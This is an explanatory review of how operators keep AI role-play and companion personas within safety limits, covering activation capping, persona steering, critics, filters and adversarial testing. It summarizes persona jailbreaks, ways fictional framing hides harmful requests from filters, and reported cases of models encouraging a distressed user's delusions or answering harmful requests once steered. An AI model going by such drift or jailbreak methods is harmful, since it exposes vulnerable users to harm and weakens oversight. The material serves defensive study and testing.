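In small models, training usually holds better than prompting, though few studies compare the two fairly. Qin and colleagues come close. On familiar characters, MD-Shield reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful answers from 25.8% to 8.6%, while the rate with a short safety reminder at the start of the model's reasoning was 33.0%. They also wrote a prompt telling Llama 3.1 8B to spot and reject the loyalty argument, which is roughly what MD-Shield teaches, but it lowered harmful answers only from 44.3% to 35.5%. The character-training tests gave similar results for personality, with system prompts giving way most easily when users told the model to drop the act.

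In one comparison on a single model, however, a method that requires no further training was safer than SaRFT. Zhao and colleagues applied this method, ROSE, to their fine-tuned Llama characters. As the model picks each word, ROSE lowers the chance of words that a deliberately unsafe prompt would make more likely. Refusal of harmful requests rose to 94.5%, compared with 87.1% for SaRFT, and ROSE also did better against jailbreaks. But the role-play score fell to 23.7, erasing more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. An operator who cares only about safety may therefore not need to retrain, but training has a clearer advantage when the character also has to stay convincing.

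Prompts also seem to work better on stronger models, which have already had extensive safety training. Anthropic's system prompt removed most of Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests, a much larger proportional reduction than any prompt achieved in the small models here. Personascope, a test covered later, also compares prompts with fine-tuning.

None of these experiments compares prompting with training as ways to set the same limit in the same model, with a user trying to get past it for fifty or a hundred turns. That comparison would matter most for companion apps, where a prompt's influence has the most time to fade.

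Until someone runs that experiment, it makes sense to divide the work between training and the prompt. Content limits and exit rules are the same for nearly every character, so the company that trains the model can build them in once. Traits specific to one character, such as Captain Marr's temper and her ignorance of electricity, belong in the prompt, where the operator can change them in a minute and a failure does little harm. An operator who fine-tunes a character should repeat the refusal tests afterwards, even if every training example looked harmless.

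## Can a persona be held in place by editing the model's internal activity?

A developer can also edit a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its prompt or weights. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in the activations that correspond to single character traits, such as sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. A developer can measure activity along a persona vector to monitor a trait, or steer along it to strengthen or weaken the trait. Lu and colleagues extended this work to the Assistant persona as a whole and tested whether they could stop a model from drifting away from it.

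### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers started with the replies they had collected in 275 roles, and kept those in which the model had taken on the role. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the words of these replies, at a layer in the middle of the model. They did the same for the default Assistant, using replies to the same questions with neutral instructions or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

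axis = average for the default Assistant − average over all fully played roles

To place a reply on the axis, they multiplied each entry of its activations by the matching entry of the axis and added the results. The sum is called the projection, and a higher projection means a more Assistant-like reply. If activations had only two entries and the axis were (1, 0), a reply with activations (3, 7) would have a projection of 3 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 3.

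A separate analysis suggests that the axis reflects a real pattern. The researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which role was the Assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the evaluator and the consultant, with the default Assistant very close to one end. The direction was also fairly similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

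Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers steered two models that had only been pretrained towards the Assistant, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a helper, such as a therapist or consultant. Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant makes it take on roles more fully. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered this way it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

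### Conversations that pull a model away

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations move a model along the axis by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding and writing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models away from it, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. The messages that moved the models furthest included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience.

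A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Practical questions can therefore bring a model back to its usual range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about investing, it was back in that range, and it refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

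In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each ideally matching one concept. One feature was active in most role-play and story replies but in only 4.3% of replies as the Assistant. When the user expressed stress, that figure rose to 23%, and some of the replies included stage directions or theatrical wording. Gemma switched into this immersive state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

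Assigned characters such as Gaston and Lestat drifted the other way in long conversations, towards the default Assistant. In a companion app, the character could fade during small talk, and the model could also drift away from the Assistant when a user is distressed, which is when an exit rule matters most.

### Does distance from the Assistant predict harm?

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 openings, each combining a role with a harmless question, and followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often the model answered the harmful questions. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.39–0.52), so distance explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model answered them.

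How harmful a persona's answers are also depends on the character's values. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies at the Assistant end rarely led to harm. An operator could therefore use the projection as an early warning, but would need another check to tell whether a character far from the Assistant is harmful.

In that experiment, the prompt assigned the role, so the correlation doesn't show that drift in emotional conversations leads to harm. The evidence that it does comes from a handful of simulated conversations. In one, the user mentioned that family members were worried about them, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama 3.3 70B claimed a special bond with a distressed user and later endorsed a message that should have prompted concern about suicide. These failures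 are serious, but the study doesn't show how often they occur with real users.

### A minimum level of Assistant

Activation capping is meant to prevent this drift. It edits the activations only when the projection falls below a set minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the minimum. The formula is exact only if v has length 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies.

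Suppose the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is −1 and the minimum, τ, is 2. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, so the formula subtracts −3v, which is the same as adding 3v, and the projection rises to 2. If v is (1, 0) and h is (−1, 7), the result is (2, 7). The second component is unrelated to the axis, so it stays the same. If the projection were 5, ⟨h, v⟩ − τ would be 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 would be 0, and h would not change.

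The name is a little confusing, because a cap usually sets a maximum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" only for a maximum. It applies both to reasoning traces to discourage a model from gaming its tests instead of doing the task.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token, including those that need no correction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared it with two methods that, like capping, act only when an activation is below a threshold. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. All the methods largely worked, but ordinary steering reduced general ability the most. It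 also caused a lot of repetition in longer conversations, including ten-turn chats with a distressed user, while the threshold methods caused much less. This supports capping only indirectly, because the threshold methods push activations past the threshold, whereas capping stops at it.

### How much harm remains

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 prompts from Shah and colleagues, each pairing a persona jailbreak with a harmful question. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The edit had to cover several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

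Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models in the study. A 60% reduction would lower those rates to about 26% and 35%. Without a jailbreak, the models answered the same questions harmfully only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore prevents most of these failures, but few operators would accept the remaining rate if capping were their only protection. New jailbreaks might also succeed more often, because the researchers chose the settings using the same tests they reported. The safety-relay study, which restored refusals by editing activations, did the same.

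The researchers also replayed the emotional conversations, keeping the user messages the same but applying capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replay doesn't show how real users would have responded to the new replies, and the researchers don't claim that those replies were the best way to handle a crisis.

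Other kinds of steering don't always preserve the model's general ability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tuned ordinary steering for seven behaviours in four models, while limiting how much general ability the model could lose. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met both goals on new data when the limit was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three.

### Other languages and longer sessions

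*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B for 31 languages, using only 30 roles and 50 questions. The English version was almost identical to the original axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.964, so a developer may not need hundreds of roles. The other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili versions had a similarity of 0.886, so measurement noise explains only a small part of the gap between Swahili and English.

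Ordinary steering towards the Assistant still cut the rate of harmful answers to one role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages. Strong steering worked about equally well whether the axis came from English or from the user's language.

The minimum used for capping transfers less well to other languages. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activations as the Assistant were below the minimum set for English. Capping would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, and the change would be largest in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure whether this makes replies worse, but a developer would be wise to set a separate minimum for each language.

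Another difficulty is that very long coding sessions can alter the default persona too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real sessions with coding agents, some lasting thousands of steps, and interrupted copies of them with personal questions. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the answers after real work were less Assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Typically, a model that would otherwise have said it had no favourite programming language named one. This is a much milder change than encouraging a delusion.

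The drop varies a lot among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6 Astra. The scores depend on the judge, though. For the main model tested on the full set of 57 sessions, the average drop was about 0.17 points with one judge but 0.04 with five judges combined.

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back along the Assistant Axis. The projection recovered, but the score for the model's answers fell by 0.24 points. The researchers steered at a single layer and added a fixed amount, so they didn't test capping. Their result shows that a model can return to the Assistant's usual position on the axis without sounding like the Assistant again, so an operator who monitored only the projection would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

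The axis also doesn't cover every way a persona limit can fail. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a direction linked to accepting a wrong answer because it is attributed to a verified source. In all five model families tested, this direction was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis. Removing the authority direction reduced how often models accepted the wrong answer by 14.6 to 52.8 percentage points in four of the families, while removing the Assistant Axis had little effect. Capping activity along the Assistant Axis would therefore probably not stop a model from deferring to a user who claims to be an official.

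### When steering makes a good character dangerous

Steering can also give a model a new persona, and the result may be less safe than the persona's description suggests. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models personas based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes conscientiousness and agreeableness. They created each persona in three ways: with a system prompt, with a system prompt plus harmless sample dialogues, and by steering along the directions for its traits. They sent the models harmful requests in eight areas, such as medicine, privacy and violence, across 5,568 test conditions.

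The table shows the average share of harmful answers for each method.

| Model | System prompt | Prompt with sample dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama, but system prompts were the most dangerous for the other three models. An operator who tested Llama only with prompts, or the others only with steering, would miss the larger risk.

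The most surprising result was for a persona that was both highly conscientious and highly agreeable. Llama answered only 3.8% of harmful requests when a system prompt set this persona, but 81.8% when steering did, the highest rate of any persona on that model. The researchers had adjusted the steering to express the personality about as strongly as the prompt did, so an exaggerated personality isn't a good explanation for the difference. The harmful answers were also coherent and on topic. For a persona low in conscientiousness, the prompt led to more harmful answers (41.4%) than steering did (29.5%).

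This probably happens because Llama's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusal, so adding conscientiousness also pushes the model away from refusing. A prompt that describes a careful, considerate person doesn't have this side effect. Li and colleagues consider the explanation specific to Llama and only partial, since it doesn't fully predict what happens when they combine traits.

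The same reversal appeared in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With stronger steering, the conscientious and agreeable persona gave harmful answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona. Another reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B, showed no clear reversal.

These findings don't contradict the capping results, because Li and colleagues added trait directions to every token and never tested the Assistant Axis, while Lu and colleagues directly measured how their edit affected harmful answers. But steering toward a trait that sounds safe can still weaken refusals. Lu and colleagues found conscientiousness among the traits most typical of the Assistant, though in different models. And a steering method that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

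Two other papers study similar side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how steering for traits such as openness, which have no obvious connection with refusing, can interfere with a model's safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests steering directions taken from models that had harmful fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Adding these directions to a model caused misbehaviour in unrelated areas more often than the fine-tuning itself did. Directions taken from models with safe fine-tuning had no comparable effect. Tests of the unedited model would miss these failures, so safety tests are best run with the steering switched on.

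### What capping could do to role-play

Capping pulls a model towards the Assistant, but operators of character apps usually want it to play someone else. The minimum that worked best in Lu and colleagues' tests was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, and a vivid character is likely to fall well below that. In Qwen 3 32B, the pirate was among the five roles least like the Assistant, so capping would probably change the model's activity in almost every sentence it writes as Captain Marr.

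It is unclear how much this would hurt her performance. None of the four ability tests measured acting, so the finding of no overall loss doesn't cover role-play. Encouragingly, the capped Qwen still agreed to play the broker of insider information, and only redirected or refused the unethical requests. But a model could become much less faithful to its personas before it stopped accepting roles.

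Two other studies add to this concern. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the features linked to immersion, characters became much simpler. The model sounded like an Assistant trying to play a character, and often began with the Assistant's usual preamble. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examined models that play human users, which developers need for testing chatbots. The direction for playing a user pointed away from assistant-like traits, so capping would push such a simulator the wrong way. Real users sometimes lose interest and leave, and steering along this direction raised the share of simulated users who lost interest and left from 48% to 67%, although they rarely left at the right moment.

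A narrower edit might keep more of the character. Danilov and colleagues found that personas retain much of the Assistant. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model was speaking as the Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. Characters in written stories mostly lacked these Assistant features. A developer could therefore try to strengthen specific features that support safe behaviour without changing the character's voice, though the study didn't test this as a defence.

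Another option is to turn capping on only when a separate check finds a harmful request or signs that the user is in a real crisis. Captain Marr could then stay brusque during a sea battle. The same formula could also enforce a hold rule, with a direction built from Marr's own replies in place of the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues tested neither idea. Ordinary capping would do much less damage to a homework tutor or a customer service bot, whose intended character is already close to the Assistant.

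### Who could use it

Capping requires access to a model's activations while it runs. Usually, only the company that trained the model or an operator running an open-weight model on its own computers has that access.

Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason before answering. In January 2026, they described using capping in a real product as an open challenge. OpenAI's activation classifiers for cyber abuse only monitor a model, so a false alarm needn't change a character's voice. Capping with a badly chosen minimum, however, can alter every reply, and the operator may not notice unless it also measures how well the model plays its characters.

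## What can prompts, filters and product design enforce?

Most operators cannot retrain a commercial model or edit its activations, but they can write the system prompt, add software that checks messages, and design the app so that some failures are harder to trigger.

### Writing limits into the system prompt

A character card, the short profile that many role-play apps use as a prompt, may give only a name, a description and a personality. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models cards of this kind with no stated limits, then had another model play a user who pushed for a particular harmful behaviour. The behaviour appeared in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Only 16.4% of the seven-turn failures occurred in the first reply. Failure rates differed widely between models, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing in 5.4% of the seven-turn conversations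 and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. No version of the test added limits to the card, so these figures are a baseline for prompts that describe only traits.

Written limits seem to help most when they are specific, and the teen-aware prompt in SAFE-Teen worked best on the behaviour it named. *RoleFUZZER* includes a detailed example, a game villain whose specification calls for menace through implication, threat and consequence, and rules out graphic detail. The specification also describes partial lapses, such as answering the player's safeword with a token "okay" and carrying on as before.

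For Captain Marr, an operator could write that she may blow up ships and buildings, that the narration never includes a usable recipe for explosives, and that she guards her trade secrets if anyone asks. The last instruction gives the model something to do instead of providing the recipe.

Repeating the prompt can counter drift in long sessions. But many of the rules that Li and colleagues repeated in 2024 concerned language and format, so a repeated content limit might not hold as well. Repeating the whole character description might also bring back a persona's early willingness to answer harmful questions, so it seems safer to repeat only the limits and exit rules. Over 100 messages, a 150-word reminder adds 1,500 words if it comes before every tenth message and 15,000 if it comes before every message.

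Reminders don't always work. A one-sentence reminder helped in the medical tests by Omar and colleagues, but a short safety reminder did not help Qwen3-8B in the MD-Shield tests.

### Critics that read the draft

A system prompt acts only before the model writes. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) added critics that review each draft. The first prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant who is privately also a mother and a school principal, and that it won't give answers that conflict with those roles' values. Two critics, one prompted as the mother and one as the principal, then accept the draft or reject it with a suggestion. The model revises until both accept or it reaches the limit on rounds, which was two in the main tests.

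The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. In the third column of figures, a written list of safety principles replaces the roles and also guides a critic.

| Model | No safety prompt | Role prompt alone | Principles with critic | Roles with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4 | 59.0 | 32.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
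| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 3.0 |

For DeepSeek-V3, unsafe answers fell from 407 to 18, mostly because of the critics. The advantage over written principles was much smaller on another benchmark, SafeEdit, where DeepSeek-V3 gave safe answers 82.0% of the time with role-based critics and 80.5% with principles and a critic. Having a critic check the draft may matter more than giving that critic a role such as mother.

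A draft that both critics accept takes three model calls instead of one. A reply that needs two revisions takes seven, or nine if the critics also check the final version. With Qwen3-8B, the critics more than doubled the average response time, from 1.9 seconds with the role prompt alone to 4.4 seconds. Zhou and colleagues report only a small delay because they compare this with the 3.7 seconds the model took without the role prompt. The role prompt cut the time because safe answers to harmful prompts tend to be short. In a companion app, where most messages are harmless and replies stay long, the delay would probably be more noticeable.

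The method also needs adapting for role-play. Giving Captain Marr the private role of a school principal would change her character. Using the critics without the role prompt improved Qwen3-8B's SafeEdit score by only 16%, from 53.5%, which is well below the 79.5% achieved with the role prompt and no critics. A school principal would also object to much of what a well-written villain says, and the study didn't test whether the critics reject harmless fiction or how they perform in long conversations.

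A different critic might suit fiction better. When the researchers tested 29 roles one at a time, without critics, all scored between 73.0% and 78.5% on SafeEdit. The editor-in-chief scored 76.0%, 2.5 points below the mother. An editor could also more plausibly approve a murder scene while cutting a dangerous recipe.

### How a filter learns what to block

A filter usually relies on a classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a message is to break a rule. Developers train it on labelled examples and then choose a threshold above which the software blocks the message. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable messages.

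The labels can come from people or from other models. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on prompts and replies that people had marked safe or unsafe, and GPT-4.1 labelled the type of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

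General filters often miss harm within a relationship. Liao, Li and colleagues gave the widely used filter Llama Guard 3 definitions of 13 harms, and it scored zero on recognising control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user. They then trained it on the failures from their tests. In each failed conversation, they found the first harmful reply, then labelled the conversation before that reply as safe and the conversation up to and including it as unsafe. The classifier learns from each pair where the conversation goes wrong, which a single label for the whole conversation would not show.

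The trained version, CompanionGuard, had F1 scores (out of 100) of 78.1 for control, 76.4 for infidelity, 46.2 for manipulation and 24.0 for disregard. On real companion conversations from another dataset, it scored 59.3 for telling safe from unsafe, compared with 30.4 for Llama Guard with the same definitions. But GPT-5.6 Luna, with no special training, did slightly better than CompanionGuard at that simpler task on the original test (78.6 against 77.5). An operator who can afford to run a strong general model on every reply may not need a specialised filter to catch harm, though CompanionGuard was much better at naming the kind of harm.

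### Why fiction confuses filters

Stories often contain words that would be alarming elsewhere. Zaratiana and colleagues read through GLiGuard's errors and found that it had flagged harmless prompts such as "Like a gun?" because of a single word. It also missed harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives, where the length of the story seemed to dilute the signs of harm. Captain Marr's app would have both problems, since cannons appear in every battle and a real request for explosives would be surrounded by several paragraphs of seafaring narrative.

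Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, measured false alarms by having 20 language models label 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. Individual models flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. In one of these, a character slips away while her captors fight among themselves, and some models labelled the scene physical aggression. An operator would probably see lower rates, because the dataset includes only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already called unsafe, which made the harmless ones unusually hard cases.

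Flag rates can be far lower on ordinary dialogue. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) ran a later version of Llama Guard on characters played by Qwen3-8B, which flagged 0.08% of lines from moral characters and 0.30% from immoral ones. If each line carries a 0.30% risk, a villain who speaks 100 lines still has about a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once.

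A filter may still block fictional violence when its instructions allow it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes apply a broad notion of what is unsafe instead of the criterion they are given.

Giving a filter context helps more reliably. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a filter that read requests and replies separately with one that reads each reply together with the conversation. Serious jailbreaks fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, partly because coded language is easier to recognise beside the request that set up the code. The same context should also help a filter identify a threat as one pirate speaking to another, although the researchers tested only weapons topics. Their final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, including both correct and mistaken refusals. A filter for cruelty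 or manipulation would probably refuse more, because these are much harder to tell apart from good fiction.

### Checking the request or the reply

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filter positions on 1,250 single-turn conversations, deliberately chosen to include many harmful prompts. It measured how often the user received a safe, relevant reply and how often they received a harmful one.

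| Filter | Useful replies | Harmful replies shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| On requests | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| On replies | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| On both | 45.8% | 0.96% |
| On replies, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% |

Filtering requests blocks many conversations that the model would have handled safely. This could block a lot of role-play, where a user's violent line often leads to a harmless reply. Filtering only replies keeps most of the useful ones but lets more harmful ones through. If the model can take actions, it may also act before the filter has checked its reply.

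In the last row, a small model rewrites each flagged reply and the filter checks the new version. This recovered nearly all the blocked conversations without exposing users to any more harmful replies. For Captain Marr, rewriting could remove the chemical details from a scene but keep the explosion. Rewriting is poorly suited to exit rules, though, because Hu and colleagues found that some rewritten replies on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis support. When a filter detects a user in crisis, the app should show that information outside the story.

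### Separating the goal from the framing

A request for an explosive has the same goal whether it comes from a pirate or a chemistry student. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate a request's goal from its framing inside the model. They built 6,269 prompts, some grouped by a shared goal with different framings and others by a shared framing with different goals.

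They then attached a small network, ReDAct, to a model whose weights they left unchanged. It turns the model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + λ₁ · L_overlap + λ₂ · L_reconstruction

The first term pulls together the goal lists of prompts with the same goal and the framing lists of prompts with the same framing, and pushes other prompts apart. The second penalises overlap between the two lists. The third requires that the lists together contain enough information to rebuild the original activations. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

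The detector, FrameShield, learns the usual range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far outside it. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so it should wrongly flag roughly 5% of similar harmless prompts. When they chose the most informative layer for each of eight models, FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations.

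On unfamiliar kinds of goal, accuracy rose in three models and fell in five, dropping from 94% to 65% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The separation of goal from framing is also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 18% of the variation in the framing list, almost as much as the framing did (22%).

The detector may work partly because of that leftover information about goals. The harmless prompts also include stories, such as a novelist's scene about getting home without drink-driving, and a framing that suits both harmless and harmful goals isn't enough to show which one a user has. For a character app, where nearly every message is fictional, the goal list looks more useful than the framing list. A filter could use it to check whether the goal would be harmful without the story. Farzam and colleagues didn't test such a filter, and like activation capping, it would require access to the model's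 activations.

### Vetting user-made characters

On platforms where users publish characters, an operator can check a character's description before anyone talks to the character. Kieserman and colleagues argue that safeguards should cover how people create and describe characters as well as what the characters say. Some warning signs are easy to find because they are in the character's name. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) lists Character.AI characters with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully".

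Language models can do much of this screening. Zhou and colleagues asked four models to judge 50 malicious role descriptions, half of them subtle, and the models caught 98% to 100% of them. However, the set contained no harmless descriptions, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Screening is also harder for fiction. A malicious description is a good reason to reject a role meant to guide an assistant's values, but a platform that rejects every malicious character also excludes fictional villains such as Joffrey.

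Vetting also can't catch harm that the description doesn't mention. In CompanionSafe, another model designed each companion around a simulated user's needs, and conversations still often went wrong by the seventh turn. In MD-Trace, likeable rogues led models to answer about as many harmful requests as villains did. An operator could use vetting to remove forbidden characters, such as sexualised minors and private individuals, and to assign a stricter filter to the remaining risky ones.

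### Controls around the conversation

A check at publication achieves little if users can rewrite the character afterwards. An operator can lock the most important fields, such as age and relationship to the user, during a chat and start a new chat whenever someone changes them. The software then checks the new description, and the earlier scenes no longer influence the model. This would stop a user from flirting with the adult Captain Marr, changing her age to fourteen on the settings page, and continuing the same chat. The model would still have to refuse if the user tried to make the same change within the story.

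A separate adult mode lets an operator allow darker or romantic scenes without allowing them for everyone. It works only as well as its age check, and it should change only which fictional scenes the filter accepts, leaving in place the limits that apply to every user.

A session break can be either a reminder to rest or the start of a new session. A reminder may help the user, but it leaves the whole conversation in the model's context. A new session removes any pressure the user has built up, which matters because most failures in the seven-turn tests came after the first reply. However, it may also bring back the persona's early willingness to answer harmful questions, and it can lose the story unless the software carries over a short summary and checks that summary too.

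With an exit button outside the chat, the model wouldn't have to determine whether "stop" is a line of dialogue, but neither a button nor a safeword can replace the exit rules.

Human reviewers can judge context that confuses a filter, but only if the filter sends them few enough cases. On a platform with 10 million replies a day, a filter that flags 0.05% of them sends 5,000 to review, which takes about 17 people reading 300 each. If the filter flagged 5%, the platform would need nearly 1,700 reviewers. Reviewers also read conversations that users believed were private, so an operator should tell users that people may read their chats and limit what reviewers can see.

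User reports can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but often only after the harm has happened, as with the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente. Families and journalists can find public characters, but only the user sees a private chat, and a user attached to a manipulative companion may be the least likely to report it. None of the studies in this section tested edit locks, adult modes, session breaks or reporting tools, so an operator who adds them should measure whether they reduce failures.

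### What a second layer adds

Operators often combine these measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests, the model wrongly answers 5% of them, and a filter misses 10% of them. The model then answers 500. If the filter fails independently of the model, it misses 50 of those, so 0.5% of the requests succeed.

But the filter may do worse on the requests that get past the model. If it misses 60% of those 500, 300 succeed, or 3% of all requests. The filter's overall miss rate can still be 10%, or 1,000 requests, if it also misses 700 that the model refused anyway. An operator who multiplied the two published rates would underestimate the share of requests that succeed by a factor of six.

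In tests by Hu and colleagues, the unfiltered models gave 46 harmful replies, and the filter missed 30 of them (65%). Fiction is likely to make the model and the filter fail on the same requests, because a long story can both lead a model to answer and hide the request from a filter.

Layers that examine different things should make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads the text with a simple probe that reads the model's activations. Their errors were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the pair stopped more jailbreaks than either alone. The layers may not need different models. The mother and principal critics made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because a critic judges the finished answer without having to play the role.

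False alarms add up across filters. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless replies, together they can block up to 4%. Before adding a filter, an operator should test it on replies the model got wrong and on a good sample of harmless scenes with villains.

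## How can persona limits be tested?

An operator who has written a prompt, added a filter and locked a character's age still has to check whether users can get past these limits. There is no agreed test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as only beginning to emerge. A tester can still build a workable plan from methods that researchers have already tried.

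### Write down each rule and a harmless twin

The first step is to word each limit so that two people would apply it in the same way. "Captain Marr should be safe" is too vague to score, but it could become "Captain Marr never gives an explosive recipe that would work outside the story", which an expert can check. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to measure its parts separately. The guide is mostly about tests of ability and doesn't cover adversarial testing, but this advice applies there too.

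Each test case then needs a harmless counterpart that looks similar but calls for a different response, to reveal over-refusal. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusals of the harmful questions in XSTest from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%, which a test using only harmful questions would have missed.

| Rule for Captain Marr | Test case | Twin |
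|---|---|---|
| No romance as a minor | The user wants the flirtation to continue in a flashback to age fourteen | The user wants a flashback to her first storm at sea |
| No usable recipes | The user asks her to dictate a formula for an explosive | The user asks her to blow up the customs house |
| Stay brusque under pressure | The user keeps insisting that she is sweet-natured | The plot gives her a reason to be kind, such as a dying shipmate |
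| Admit to being an AI | The user sincerely asks whether a person is typing | A cabin boy in the story asks whether she is human |

### Choose characters, pressures and lengths

A platform with many characters should test at least a hero, a likeable rogue and a villain, since rogues were about as risky as villains in MD-Trace. The tester should also run the same requests with no persona as a baseline. The tests should use the prompt, filters and settings that customers will get, including any activation steering, because a persona that is safe when created by a prompt can be unsafe when created by steering.

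A tester could start with the six kinds of pressure in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026): trying to override the agent's role, probing its ethical limits, drawing it into contradictions, confusing it with ambiguous messages, challenging it with claims of authority, and manipulating it emotionally. Tests of a companion app for teenagers would also need users who turn down outside help, as in SAFE-Teen.

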